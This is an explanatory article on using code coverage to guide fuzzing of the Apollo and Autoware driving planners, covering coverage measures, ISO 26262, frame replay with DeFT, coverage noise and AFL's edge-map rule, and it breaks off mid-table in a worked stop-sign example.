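# Code coverage as a guide for fuzzing autonomous-driving planners, and its limits

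## Planners, fuzzers and code coverage

Fuzzing tests software automatically. A program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, runs the software on each one and checks for failures. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input executes, and they build new inputs from the ones that reached previously unexecuted code. Researchers have applied fuzzing to autonomous-vehicle software, where each input is a traffic situation, or scenario, consisting of a road, a route, and other road users who brake, turn or step off the kerb. Testers call the vehicle the software controls the ego vehicle.

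Much of this work targets the planner, the part of the software that decides the manoeuvre and computes the path and speed to follow. According to *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the planner has historically been the module with the most bugs. It is also awkward to fuzz, because its worst failures differ greatly from those that fuzzers are usually built to find.

### What a planner receives and returns

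The planner belongs to a driving stack, the set of modules that drive the vehicle. Localization works out where the vehicle is. Perception detects traffic lights and other road users, and prediction estimates where those road users will go next. The planner then computes a trajectory, and control turns it into steering, throttle and braking. Each module runs at its own pace, publishing its results as messages on a shared bus and subscribing to the kinds of message it needs.

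A frame is one planning cycle. Huai and colleagues define its input as a snapshot of four messages: the route, the vehicle's current location, the state of the traffic lights, and the predicted movements of nearby obstacles. The planner also uses a detailed map. It outputs a trajectory, which is a list of points that each give a position and the time the vehicle should be there. The two stacks that most researchers use are Apollo and Autoware. In Apollo, each point also includes a speed and an acceleration (Apollo, *Class Architecture and Overview*). In Autoware, a trajectory usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second (Autoware, *Planning component design*). The vehicle follows only the first part of each trajectory before the next frame replaces it.

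The messages in the snapshot depend on when they arrive. Apollo's *Planning Component Introduction* explains that new messages from prediction, localization and the chassis start a frame, while the planner stores route and traffic-light messages for use when a frame begins. If a localization message arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner works from an older position.

Huai and colleagues found that the planners of both Apollo and Autoware are deterministic, so the same input yields the same trajectory, but runs of the whole stack can differ because message timing varies. They reran 658 Apollo scenarios that had ended in a collision nine times each. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 recurred every time. To repeat a planner's mistake exactly, a tester has to record the messages and feed them to the planner alone. The messages must be in their original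 order because the planner carries some memory from one frame to the next.

### Apollo and Autoware

Apollo, the open-source driving stack of the Chinese company Baidu, which also runs a robotaxi service in Wuhan, dominates the research. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the usual reasons for choosing it: Apollo is prominent, it has commercial users, and many earlier studies tested it.

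Apollo's planner has three layers, which *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. At the top, the planner assigns the current situation to one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane, stopping at a stop sign or parking. (Apollo calls these "scenarios", a term easily confused with test scenarios.) The choice depends on the ego vehicle's state and on fixed features such as the road, its signs and its traffic lights. Each scene consists of stages, which run in a set order. An unprotected right turn at a traffic light has three stages: the vehicle stops at the line, creeps into the intersection, then cruises through. Each stage calls a series of tasks, which do the computing. Some tasks are deciders, which settle low-level behaviour so that the trajectory is safe, and others are optimizers, which make the trajectory more efficient. Most stages share a set of common tasks.

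Autoware, by contrast, runs lane driving and parking in parallel, according to the comparison of the two stacks in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025). A selector activates one of them based on how close the vehicle is to its destination. Lane driving is handled by a chain of components. One plans a path, including lane changes and avoidance of parked cars. Another sets speeds to satisfy traffic rules at crosswalks, intersections and lights. Others smooth the path and adjust the speed for obstacles. A separate validator checks the finished trajectory before it reaches control.

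Apollo, by contrast, computes trajectories only for scenes it has selected. Jung and colleagues say this reduces computation. It also means that the code specific to valet parking does not run until a test scenario brings the ego vehicle to a parking space, even after thousands of other scenarios.

Both designs consist largely of hand-written rules, which code coverage relies on. A neural network runs the same few lines of arithmetic for every input, and its numerical weights determine its behaviour. Autoware 2.0 offers a neural-network planner, the Diffusion Planner, as an option, but the rule-based one remains the default.

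### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer for driving software keeps a corpus of seeds, which are scenarios it uses as starting points. It picks a seed and applies a mutation, for instance by moving another car ten metres closer or making that car brake earlier. It then runs the new scenario in a simulator with the driving software in control and checks the run against an oracle, the rule that defines failure. Finally, it decides whether to add the new scenario to the corpus, then picks another seed and repeats the process.

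Kim and colleagues' SafePlanner fills a population with copies of one seed scenario, mutates the behaviour of the other vehicles in each copy, simulates them all, and scores each run by how close it came to a failure. The highest-scoring scenarios become the parents of the next generation. Its oracles report a failure when the ego vehicle collides, becomes immobile, or does not complete its mission.

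Without the last step, fuzzing is just random testing, which *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* uses as a baseline. The baseline fuzzer draws scenarios from the corpus and mutates them at random, with no feedback from earlier runs. A good fuzzer's advantage over this baseline comes from its guidance signal, the measurement that determines which scenarios it keeps and varies further. SafePlanner uses closeness to failure as its signal. Another candidate is code coverage, the classic signal in ordinary fuzzing.

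Ordinary fuzzers look mostly for crashes. When a malformed image file makes a viewer read memory it does not own, the operating system kills the program, so the oracle can easily detect the failure. A driving failure may not crash the program. Huai and colleagues describe a scenario in which the ego vehicle has to drive around a stationary car, beyond which a second car is waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 simulations, the ego vehicle pulled in behind the waiting car and stopped. In other runs it drew up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit that car. The planner ran normally even in the runs that ended in a collision, and the trajectories it returned were well formed.

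A program crash usually leaves a trace that points to a particular instruction, but a driving failure can build up over many frames. Kim and colleagues name this as one of the main obstacles to finding the responsible scene, stage or task. The number of driving failures is also a poor guide to the number of defects, meaning faults in the planner's code, settings or design, because one defect can produce many failures. Kim and colleagues traced 520 hazardous runs to 15 root causes.

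### Four ways of counting executed code

Code coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has executed. The share depends on what one counts, as a small invented function shows. The function takes the distance in metres to the vehicle ahead, the state of the traffic light and the speed limit, and returns a target speed in metres per second.

```
1  double target_speed(double gap, bool red, double limit) {
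2      double v = limit;
3      if (gap < 20.0)
4          v = gap / 2.0;
5      if (red || gap < 5.0)
6          v = 0.0;
7      return v;
8  }
```

Function coverage counts the functions that at least one test has entered. Line coverage counts executed lines, and this function has six executable lines, 2 to 7. Decision coverage, also called branch coverage, counts the true and false outcomes of each decision, and the two `if` statements here have four. Edge coverage counts the jumps taken between blocks, the branch-free stretches of code into which a compiler divides the function. Each possible jump is an edge. The `||` on line 5 means "or", and the program checks the right-hand side only if the left-hand side is false, so line 5 contains two tests with two ways out each. Line 3 has two more ways out, and lines 4 and 6 have one each, so the function has eight edges.

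Input A is a gap of 12 metres at a red light, and input B is a gap of 50 metres at a green light. The limit is 15 in both.

| Measure | Total | After input A | After inputs A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function coverage | 1 function | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Line coverage | 6 lines | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) |
| Decision coverage | 4 outcomes | 2 (50%) | 4 (100%) |
| Edge coverage | 8 edges | 4 (50%) | 7 (88%) |

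Input A alone executes every line, because both `if` conditions are true. Input B executes no new lines, but it adds the two missing decision outcomes and three more edges. The remaining edge is taken when a vehicle is less than 5 metres away at a green light. Decision coverage does not require this case, because the red light has already made the decision on line 5 true.

Safety engineers have a stricter measure for this kind of gap, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is one elementary test, such as `red`, and a decision is the whole expression. According to Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, MC/DC requires that the tests use every entry and exit point of the program, that every decision and every condition take all its outcomes, and that each condition independently affect the outcome of its decision.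 Inputs A and B show the independent effect of `red`, because the light changes, `gap < 5.0` stays false, and the decision flips. A third input C, with a gap of 3 metres at a green light, does the same for `gap < 5.0` and also covers the eighth edge.

The usual form of MC/DC needs at least N + 1 tests for a decision with N conditions, so three here. A looser variant, masking MC/DC, lets several conditions change at once if the others cannot affect the outcome. Kvalsvik gives its minimum as 2√N, rounded up, so a decision with nine conditions needs at least six tests instead of ten.

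Suppose the programmer had typed `gap * 2.0` on line 4. Input A would set the speed to 24 there, and line 6 would correctly overwrite it with 0. Input B skips line 4. Input C would set the speed to 6 and then, correctly, to 0. All three tests would pass, and all the coverage measures, including MC/DC, would be at 100%, but the function would still set a target speed of 24 metres per second for a car 12 metres behind another at a green light.

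### Judging a test suite and steering a search

The older use of coverage is to judge whether testing was sufficient. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) reports that people in industry commonly take high branch coverage as a sign of a "good enough" test suite. It also warns that even complete MC/DC does not guarantee that code has no faults, as the mistyped line above illustrates.

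For cars, the main reference is ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It grades safety-related components by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. In clause 9.4.4 of the standard's software part, ISO (2018) requires developers to measure the structural coverage of each safety-related software unit, and recommends these measures:

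| Measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Branch coverage | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| MC/DC | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

Statement coverage, which is similar to line coverage, is recommended less strongly at the higher levels, probably because full branch coverage already includes it. For whole architectures, where units work together, *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) lists function coverage as recommended at levels A and B and highly recommended at C and D.

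ISO 26262's clause on code coverage sets no required percentage, though writers on testing often describe the rule as stricter than it is. Kvalsvik says that the standard mandates MC/DC, and *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* says that it enforces complete MC/DC. Under the clause, developers whose coverage is insufficient must either add tests or give a rationale, for example that some code exists only for debugging or for other configurations of the product. A low coverage target, or the lack of one, also needs a rationale. Developers may also have to show that instrumentation, the extra code that records what a program executes, leaves the test results unchanged.

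It is doubtful that research software meets such rules well. Tabani and colleagues examined Apollo against the standard's software guidelines in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*. They point out that much autonomous-driving software was never meant for safety-critical use.

ISO (2018) also limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system drives when it works as designed. A planner that faithfully executes a poor rule for merging therefore falls largely outside it. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) names two standards that address this problem, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. In that setting, coverage means how much of the vehicle's operational domain the tests have sampled, which can be low when code coverage is high, and vice versa.

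Fuzzers also use code coverage to guide their search, but they need different information from it than an assessor does. An assessor looks at the level of coverage. Covering only 60% of branches is worrying, and somebody has to explain the other 40%. A fuzzer uses only the change in coverage, which shows whether a scenario reached something that no earlier one did. Dead code that no input can execute therefore lowers the assessor's percentage but doesn't affect the fuzzer. When coverage reaches its ceiling, an assessor can be satisfied, but the fuzzer can no longer use coverage to guide its search.

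The invented function shows how soon that can happen. A fuzzer that counts lines would discard input B because it covers no new lines, while one that counts edges would keep A, B and C. Neither would keep a gap of 12 metres at a green light, the input that exposes the mistyped line, because earlier inputs have already covered every line and edge it executes. If the fuzzer happened to generate that input, a good oracle could still detect the excessive speed, but coverage would not guide the fuzzer towards similar inputs.

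## Measuring coverage while a planner runs

To measure a planner's coverage, the tester compiles it with options that add counters to its code, runs some scenarios, and converts the counts into a percentage. Running the scenarios is the hard part, because a planner does nothing useful unless other modules, or a realistic substitute for them, keep sending it messages.

### From source code to a percentage

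Apollo's and Autoware's planners are C++ programs. The standard free tools for measuring C++ coverage are gcov, which comes with the GNU compiler, and lcov, which gathers gcov's results for a whole project. *Scientific Software Engineering in a Nutshell* (2009) describes the basic steps, in which a developer compiles the program with the options `-fprofile-arcs -ftest-coverage`, runs it, and then runs gcov on each source file to see how many times each line ran.

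*An open-source sensor platform for analysis of group dynamics* (2019) explains that two kinds of file link these steps. The compiler writes a `.gcno` file containing the program's flow graph for each source file. The running program writes its counts to `.gcda` files. Gcov needs both, and lcov then combines the results in a single file.

The counts normally reach the disk only when the program exits. A planner runs until somebody stops it, so the harness, the code that feeds it inputs and collects its outputs, has to shut it down cleanly or tell it to write its counters. Killing the process loses them. Later runs add their counts to the existing files, as they would for the `target_speed` function with inputs A (12 metres, red light) and B (50 metres, green light):

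| Line | Run with A | Run with B | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A line is covered if its merged count is above zero. Fuzzing also requires the coverage from each scenario, but the merged column doesn't show which run executed line 4, so the harness must save and reset the counters after every run.

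Many fuzzers keep coverage counts in memory instead of writing them to files. A compiler pass, a step inside the compiler that rewrites the program, adds a counter to each edge, and the fuzzer reads the counters after each input.

Branch counts need more care than line counts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used lcov on Autoware in *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, but left out its branch figures because they did not match the branches in the source code. This is probably because gcov counts branches in the compiled program. Many C++ function calls can end in an exception, and each of those calls adds a branch that is not in the source code.

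Apollo's build tool, Bazel, has a coverage command that instruments the code. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, used it on the planner of Apollo 7.0. They drove the ego vehicle along routes through a San Francisco map with 91 junctions and through three maps they had generated, with eight junctions each. The routes on the San Francisco map covered 8,275 lines, and those on the generated maps covered 8,232, 8,205 and 8,238. The lines reached only on the San Francisco map were related to mistakes in the map file, such as crosswalks without an identifier, so its slightly higher coverage came from those mistakes and not from richer traffic.

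### What goes into the total

Tang and colleagues reported coverage as numbers of lines. A percentage also needs a denominator, which the tester chooses. Suppose a set of scenarios executes 6,000 of a planner's 10,000 lines of planning code. On the map in use, 2,000 of the 10,000 lines can never run because they deal with parking or with options that are switched off. The scenarios also execute 1,000 of the 5,000 lines of shared library code that the planner calls.

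| Code counted | Lines executed | Lines in total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning code | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Planning code that these tests can reach | 6,000 | 8,000 | 75% |
| Planning code and libraries | 7,000 | 15,000 | 47% |

All three rows use the same scenarios. Published figures also differ in this way. Kim and colleagues, who wrote their own instrumentation, reached 83.63% of functions and 63.22% of decisions in Apollo's planner after excluding unreachable code, code that only a configuration change could activate, and scenes they did not test. Comparing those percentages with another fuzzer's requires knowing what that fuzzer counted.

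Counting library code, unlike counting unreachable code, affects a fuzzer's guidance, because a scenario that reaches a new line in a geometry routine then counts as progress even if the planner made no new decision.

### What Autoware's own tests cover

Wang and colleagues measured how much of Autoware's code its developers' unit tests execute. Unit tests call individual functions with chosen arguments, so they need neither a simulator nor a stream of messages. Autoware has ten modules, each made up of packages. Every module had tests that ran except perception and sensing, whose performance depends more on neural networks and sensors than on the logic of the code.

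| Module | Packages with tests | Functions covered | Functions with branches covered | Lines covered within the covered functions with branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 14 of 44 | 296 of 451 (66%) | 123 of 169 (73%) | 94.6% |
| Control | 5 of 13 | 149 of 204 (73%) | 78 of 97 (80%) | 85.6% |
| Evaluator | 4 of 4 | 46 of 49 (94%) | 26 of 27 (96%) | 93.8% |
| Localization | 3 of 9 | 23 of 56 (41%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 77.8% |
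| Map | 2 of 4 | 5 of 29 (17%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 86.0% |
| Planning | 8 of 21 | 210 of 1,313 (16%) | 125 of 766 (16%) | 90.8% |
| Simulator | 3 of 3 | 53 of 74 (72%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 91.4% |
| Vehicle | 1 of 5 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 94.7% |
| Total | 40 of 103 | 803 of 2,206 (36%) | 390 of 1,129 (35%) | 89.4% |

Overall line coverage was 17.7%, but it was 89.4% within the functions that contain branches and were called by at least one test. Autoware's developers fairly thoroughly tested the functions they wrote tests for, but they wrote none for most functions. Planning has by far the most functions and the lowest share of them covered. Its 16% overstates the share for planning as a whole, because the table includes only functions from packages that have tests, and 13 of the 21 planning packages have none.

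Wang and colleagues sorted the uncovered code into four kinds: whole files, auxiliary functions, the bodies of `if` statements whose conditions never became true, and exception-handling code. One of the auxiliary functions computes the velocities along a trajectory. Low unit-test coverage means that no unit test checks such a function by itself, but a simulated drive may well execute it many times a second.

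They then tried to fill the gaps automatically. They judged the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL and the path-exploring tool KLEE difficult to apply, because neither supports a parallel-computing library that Autoware needs and Autoware is hard to compile into the form the tools require. They instead used two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, to write unit tests.

When the models saw only the function's signature and source file, 22% and 27% of their test files compiled. On the 390 functions that the developers' tests already covered, the models' tests reached line coverage of 13.9% and 11.4%. Wang and colleagues then added the necessary headers and dependencies, a description of the function, and examples of code that calls it. The share of files that compiled rose to 30% and 33%, and line coverage rose to 18.4% and 23.0%.

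The more useful test was on 736 functions that the developers had missed, 639 of them in planning. The two models' tests covered 5.2% and 6.7% of the lines in these functions, and 4.2% and 6.0% of the lines in the planning functions. Most failures were compilation errors, often calls to functions that did not exist. Both models date from 2024, and the procedure did not let them read the compiler's messages and try again, as coding agents now routinely do, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model would add.

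### A whole stack or a planner alone

Unit tests leave out the long series of frames that makes planning difficult, in which each trajectory affects what the planner receives next. A fuzzer can preserve this feedback by running the whole stack in a simulator. If the planner brakes, the next localization message shows a slower vehicle, and the distance to the car behind shrinks. The messages are consistent because they all describe one simulated world.

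Running a planner in simulation is slow. In Huai and colleagues' experiments on Apollo, one simulation took between 35 and 138 seconds on average, depending on which tool generated the scenarios. At 90 seconds each, one simulator can run 960 scenarios a day, while an ordinary fuzzer can try that many inputs on a small program in a second.

Lighter set-ups leave out parts of the stack. Tang and colleagues used Apollo's built-in sim-control mode, which publishes localization, chassis and prediction messages without an outside simulator. Their own script sent the routes and traffic-light states, and it always set the lights to green. Apollo enters its scene for unprotected right turns only when the light is red, so none of that scene's code ran on any of the four maps, and a tester who saw only the coverage report might have blamed the routes.

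The other kind of harness passes messages straight to the module under test, without a simulator. Apollo's *How to Write and Run Fuzz Test* shows how to build one, with ready-made targets in the control and prediction modules. Its main example is the control module, which takes four kinds of message: localization, the planned trajectory, the chassis state, and driver commands. The tester writes a function, `FuzzTarget()`, that passes these messages to the module and has it compute a driving command.

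Apollo's harness uses a library that changes message fields according to each message's format, so that every mutated message is still valid. Flipping random bits would mostly produce messages that Apollo could not decode. The tester compiles the harness with Clang and the option `-fsanitize=fuzzer,address,undefined`, which adds the fuzzer with its coverage counters and two checkers, one for memory errors and one for operations that C++ leaves undefined. Seeds can come from the sample messages in each module's test data. When an input reaches a new program path, the fuzzer saves it in a corpus folder, which parallel jobs can share.

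The guide describes one crash that this method found. The control module looked up the first point of a trajectory without checking that the trajectory had any points, so an empty one made it read invalid memory. The developers added a check. The harness in the guide also skips any message with an empty trajectory, because this type of fuzzer stops when the program under test exits and would otherwise keep stopping at crashes it had already found. The fuzzer never tests the inputs that such filters exclude.

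A planner harness on the same pattern would pass the four messages of a frame to the planner, but valid messages can be unrealistic. A mutated frame could put the ego vehicle in a lake or make a lorry jump 40 metres between frames. Code that runs only in such cases would still count as new coverage. The memory checker would also miss driving failures that do not crash the program.

The harness also has to preserve the planner's state between frames. If it restarted the planner for every frame, the planner would probably never reach the creeping stage of Apollo's unprotected right turn. According to Huai and colleagues, an earlier fuzzer called PlanFuzz dealt with this by modifying the planner to save and restore its state.

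### Rebuilding frames from recorded messages

DeFT, the method of Huai and colleagues, gets realistic frames without modifying the planner. It records the messages on the bus during an ordinary simulation and works out afterwards which of them the planner used for each trajectory. It has to search for these messages because the bus does not show which ones had reached the planner when a frame began.

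DeFT first discards every message published after the trajectory, since the planner cannot have used it. The frame must have begun between the arrival of the message that triggered it, usually a prediction, and the publication of the trajectory. DeFT picks a random moment in that interval and selects one message of each kind from before that moment. It is more likely to select newer messages, but can select older ones because delivery can be slow. It never selects a message older than the one of the same kind in the previous frame.

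It then feeds all the frames to the planner in order, which rebuilds the planner's memory along the way, and compares each new trajectory *P′* with the original *P*:

E(P, P′) = √ Σᵢ [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² + (yᵢ − y′ᵢ)² ]

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) are the positions in the two trajectories at the same moment. If two 100-point trajectories differ by one centimetre at every point, the distance is 0.1 metres. DeFT accepts the frame if the distance is below a chosen threshold.

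Huai and colleagues reran 658 collisions nine times each. The collisions came from 6,158 scenarios built by eight published generators. In 187 cases, or 28%, at least one rerun did not reproduce the collision.

The trajectories varied far more than the collisions. The original runs contained 231,463 trajectories. Rerunning the simulations reproduced an average of only 1,116 exactly, while DeFT's frames reproduced 224,888. With a looser threshold of about seven metres, the reruns matched 166,729 on average and DeFT matched 229,915. DeFT also reproduced the faulty trajectory behind each of the 658 collisions every time.

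Huai and colleagues ran an official test suite on Autoware ten times. The median distance between a rerun's trajectories and the original ones was 0.31 to 0.87 metres without DeFT and zero with it. Many of the scenarios were simple drives along a straight road, so busier traffic might well have produced larger differences between runs.

Replaying the frames without the simulator took 19 to 86 seconds per scenario on average. Including the time to rebuild the frames, the total was 6% to 13% less than for a simulation with most generators, and 5% more with one. The planner itself is slow, typically taking about 220 milliseconds per frame on the test system. Replay saves more time on intermittent failures because one replay is enough to reproduce them. DeFT cut the average time to reproduce a collision by 44% to 78%.

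At that speed, a fuzzer that mutated single frames could test four or five a second, still hundreds of times as many tests as whole simulations allow. DeFT doesn't do this, and its recordings would only partly support it because recorded messages don't change in response to the planner's output. If a mutation makes the planner brake where it originally accelerated, the next recorded frame still shows the vehicle speeding up, and the frames after that don't match the planner's new decision either.

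### Coverage that changes from run to run

Huai and colleagues' results suggest that coverage may vary between runs of the same scenario. If the same scenario leads to different trajectories, it probably also executes somewhat different code, and a fuzzer may then credit a scenario with new coverage that came from the timing of a message. This is an inference, since Huai and colleagues did not measure coverage and the direct measurements of coverage noise come from other kinds of software.

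Shi, Bell and Marinov (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing*, ran the tests of 30 Java projects 17 times each. No test failed, but for 22% of statements, at least one test executed the statement in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from zero for a small web filter to 74% for a client-server program. One of their examples is a loop that waits for a task to finish. If the task finishes before the check begins, the loop body never runs, and the program is correct either way. In ten runs of the project containing this loop, nine tests reached it at least once, but only four reached it every time.

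*Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Gruber and Fraser, 2023) reports that, in Python projects, coverage varied in 80.3% of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, and in 11.9% of stable tests. Scenarios that end in a collision on some runs but not others resemble the flaky tests. A planner's behavior depends on when messages arrive, so it is more like a client-server program than a web filter.

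Coverage totals are steadier. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (2026) compares the line coverage of flaky Java tests before and after repair, and the average ratio of the two lies between 0.992 and 1.042 for each type of flakiness. Fluctuations still bother developers who track coverage. *Code, Test, and Coverage Evolution in Mature Software Systems* (Bailey and Cadar, 2025) reports that the developers of the text editor Vim set their automatic checks to ignore drops of less than 0.05%, and that those of the download tool Curl stopped using a coverage-tracking service after seeing large swings.

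An assessor can tolerate total coverage that varies by a fraction of a percent between runs, but the variation matters more to a fuzzer, which keeps a scenario if it reaches even one new branch. Suppose a branch runs in 5% of simulations, whatever the scenario, because it needs a message to arrive late. After 100 scenarios, the chance that at least one has executed the branch is over 99%. The fuzzer adds the first scenario that reaches it to its corpus, although a rerun would have only a 5% chance of reaching the branch again.

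Repeated runs help, but how to combine them depends on the purpose. Shi and colleagues wanted to know what a test could reach, so they collected everything it reached in any of 16 runs. Gruber and Fraser were looking for the cause of flakiness, and counted a line as covered by a flaky test only if every run executed it. A fuzzer could apply this stricter rule to scenarios that seem to add coverage. With two reruns, a branch that runs 5% of the time would appear in both only once in 400 cases. Each check would take a few minutes of simulation, and the fuzzer would also discard some scenarios that reach important code only occasionally.

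Measuring a planner while it runs can disturb the drive. For comparison with DeFT, Huai and colleagues recorded the planner's inputs from inside the planner, which added 50 milliseconds to each frame, increasing its latency by 22.75%. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second covers 0.75 metres in that time. The trajectory would arrive later and the next frame might start from different messages, so such a delay can probably change the behaviour that the tester is trying to measure. However, this figure is for saving messages to disk. Coverage counters only add to numbers in memory, and the delay they cause in a planner could be quite different.

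Some evidence suggests that the worry is exaggerated, at least for ordinary programs. In *On the Effect of Instrumentation on Test Flakiness*, Rasheed, Dietrich and Tahir (2023) ran the tests of nine Java programs 20 times without instrumentation and 20 times with each of five tools, two of which measure coverage. Instrumentation rarely changed a test's outcome. In one program, the coverage tool JaCoCo lengthened the tests from 179 to 252 seconds without changing the results. In most of the others, JaCoCo made little difference to the running time. But Rasheed and colleagues compared only whether tests passed, and most unit tests, unlike a moving vehicle, do not depend on meeting a deadline.

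To keep the delay out of the simulation, a tester could adapt DeFT's approach by simulating each scenario with the ordinary planner and recording the messages. The tester would then rebuild the frames from those messages and replay them through an instrumented copy of the planner, where the extra milliseconds would not affect the drive. The resulting coverage would be for the recorded drive, but another simulation of the same scenario could still turn out differently.

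## How new coverage decides which scenarios are kept

The best-known rule for deciding whether an input has reached something new comes from AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a fuzzer for ordinary programs such as file readers. Its successor, AFL++, still uses the rule, and libFuzzer, the fuzzer built into Apollo's harness, uses much the same one.

### The edge map and the count ranges

AFL records coverage in a map, an array of 65,536 one-byte counters that each stand for an edge. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which describes the original design, the compiler gives every block of code a random number. When the program enters a block, it XORs that block's number with the previous block's number shifted right by one bit. The result is the position of the counter to increase.

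Suppose block A is numbered 1100 and block B is numbered 1010. For a jump from A to B, shifting A right by one bit gives 0110, and XORing that with B gives 1100, or position 12. For a jump from B to A, shifting B gives 0101, and XORing that with A gives 1001, or position 9. Without the shift, both jumps would increase the same counter.

Two unrelated edges can still share a position in the map, and their shared counter can hide a new edge. According to AFL++, about 7% of edges share a position in a program with 10,000 branch points, and 30% do in one with 50,000. A large planner compiled with its libraries might therefore need a bigger map.

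After each run, the fuzzer sorts every count into one of eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A block that runs twice instead of once may reflect a real change in behaviour, while a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 rarely does. Debian's *MapDensity.md*, a guide packaged with a recent version of AFL++, gives the same ranges. *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) defines an input as new if it puts at least one edge into a range that no earlier input produced for that edge. The order of events over the whole run does not matter, so the fuzzer discards an input that takes a unique route through the program if every edge's count falls in a range already seen for that edge.

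### The loop

In simplified form, the whole procedure is:

```
corpus = the starting inputs
seen   = the count ranges they produce on each edge

repeat until stopped:
    favoured = a small part of corpus that covers every edge seen so far
    seed = the next input in corpus
    if seed is not in favoured:
        usually skip it
    shorten seed where this leaves its coverage unchanged
    repeat energy(seed) times:
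        input  = mutate(seed)
        counts = run(input)
        if the run failed:
            save input as a failure
        else if any edge has a count range not yet in seen:
            add input to corpus
            add its count ranges to seen
```

A new input joins the corpus alongside its parent. This lets the fuzzer pursue several incompatible directions at once, but it also fills the corpus with inputs whose coverage later ones include. AFL therefore selects a set of favoured seeds. It scores each seed by multiplying its running time by its file size, as shown in *afl fuzz queue*, Android's copy of the relevant source file. For each edge, the candidate is the lowest-scoring seed that covers it. AFL favours the candidate for the first edge, marks every edge that seed covers, and moves on to the next unmarked edge.

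The favoured set is usually five to ten times smaller than the corpus. The other seeds stay in the corpus, but the fuzzer skips 99% of them while any favoured seed has not yet been mutated. Otherwise, it skips 95% of those it has already mutated and 75% of those it has not. Separate tools, `afl-cmin` for AFL++ and the `-merge=1` option in LLVM's *libFuzzer*, remove redundant inputs permanently.

The last choice is how many mutations a seed gets, which AFL++ calls its energy. The original AFL gave too many mutations to seeds that follow common paths, such as the paths that reject invalid files. Fioraldi and colleagues describe newer schedules that set a seed's energy based on how often the fuzzer has picked it, how many generated inputs had the same coverage, and how that number compares with the average. One schedule, `rare`, gives more energy to seeds that cover edges few others reach. On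 a planner, a schedule like this would shift mutations from ordinary lane following to, say, an unusual intersection.

AFL++ reports two experiments on GNU patch, a program that applies changes to text files. One started with a dummy text file, and the other started with a valid patch file and allowed only simple mutations.

| What guided the fuzzer | Edges reached from a dummy file | Edges reached from a valid file | Distinct crashes from a valid file |
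|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 265 | 1,409 | 0 |
| New blocks | 1,130 | 1,649 | 0 |
| New edges | 2,070 | 1,734 | 0 |
| New edges and new count ranges | 2,597 | 2,040 | 1 |

Coverage-guided fuzzing reached almost ten times as many edges as blind mutation when both started from the dummy file, but only 45% more when both started from the valid one. Much of the benefit in the first experiment came from finding inputs that matched the patch file format. A scenario fuzzer usually starts with valid scenarios, so the second comparison probably better indicates how much it can gain from coverage guidance.

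### Five scenarios at a stop sign

An invented function shows which scenarios the rule keeps and which it discards. It is loosely based on the stop, creep and cruise stages that Apollo uses at some intersections.

```
1  double stop_sign_speed(double speed, std::vector<double> gaps) {
2      if (speed > 0.5)
3          return 0.0;        // stop
4      for (double gap : gaps)
5          if (gap < 4.0)
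6              return 0.4;    // creep
7      return 5.0;            // cruise
8  }
```

The inputs are the ego vehicle's speed in metres per second and, for each car on the crossing road, the number of seconds until it reaches the intersection. The output is a target speed. If the ego vehicle is still moving, it has to stop. Once it has stopped, it creeps forward if any car is less than four seconds away, and otherwise crosses.

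The four-second limit is the defect, because the ego vehicle needs six seconds to clear the intersection. If it sets off with a gap of four to six seconds, the two vehicles collide unless the other driver brakes.

The function has six edges, two out of each of lines 2, 4 and 5. A fuzzer with an empty corpus runs these scenarios in order, calling the function once for each:

| Scenario | Speed (m/s) | Gaps (s) | Branch | What happens |
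|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 | stop | The vehicle brakes |
| B | 0 | 2 | creep | The vehicle waits for a close car |
| C | 0 | 20 | cruise | The vehicle crosses safely |
| D | 0 | 20 and 25 | cruise | The vehicle crosses safely |
| E | 0 | 6.3 | cruise | The vehicle clears the intersection 0.3 seconds before the other car arrives |

The next table shows the map after each run, with the count ranges seen so far on each edge. Edge "5→4" is the jump back to the loop after the code checks a car that is far enough away.

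| After | 2→3 | 2→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 5→4 | 4→7 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | keep |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | keep |
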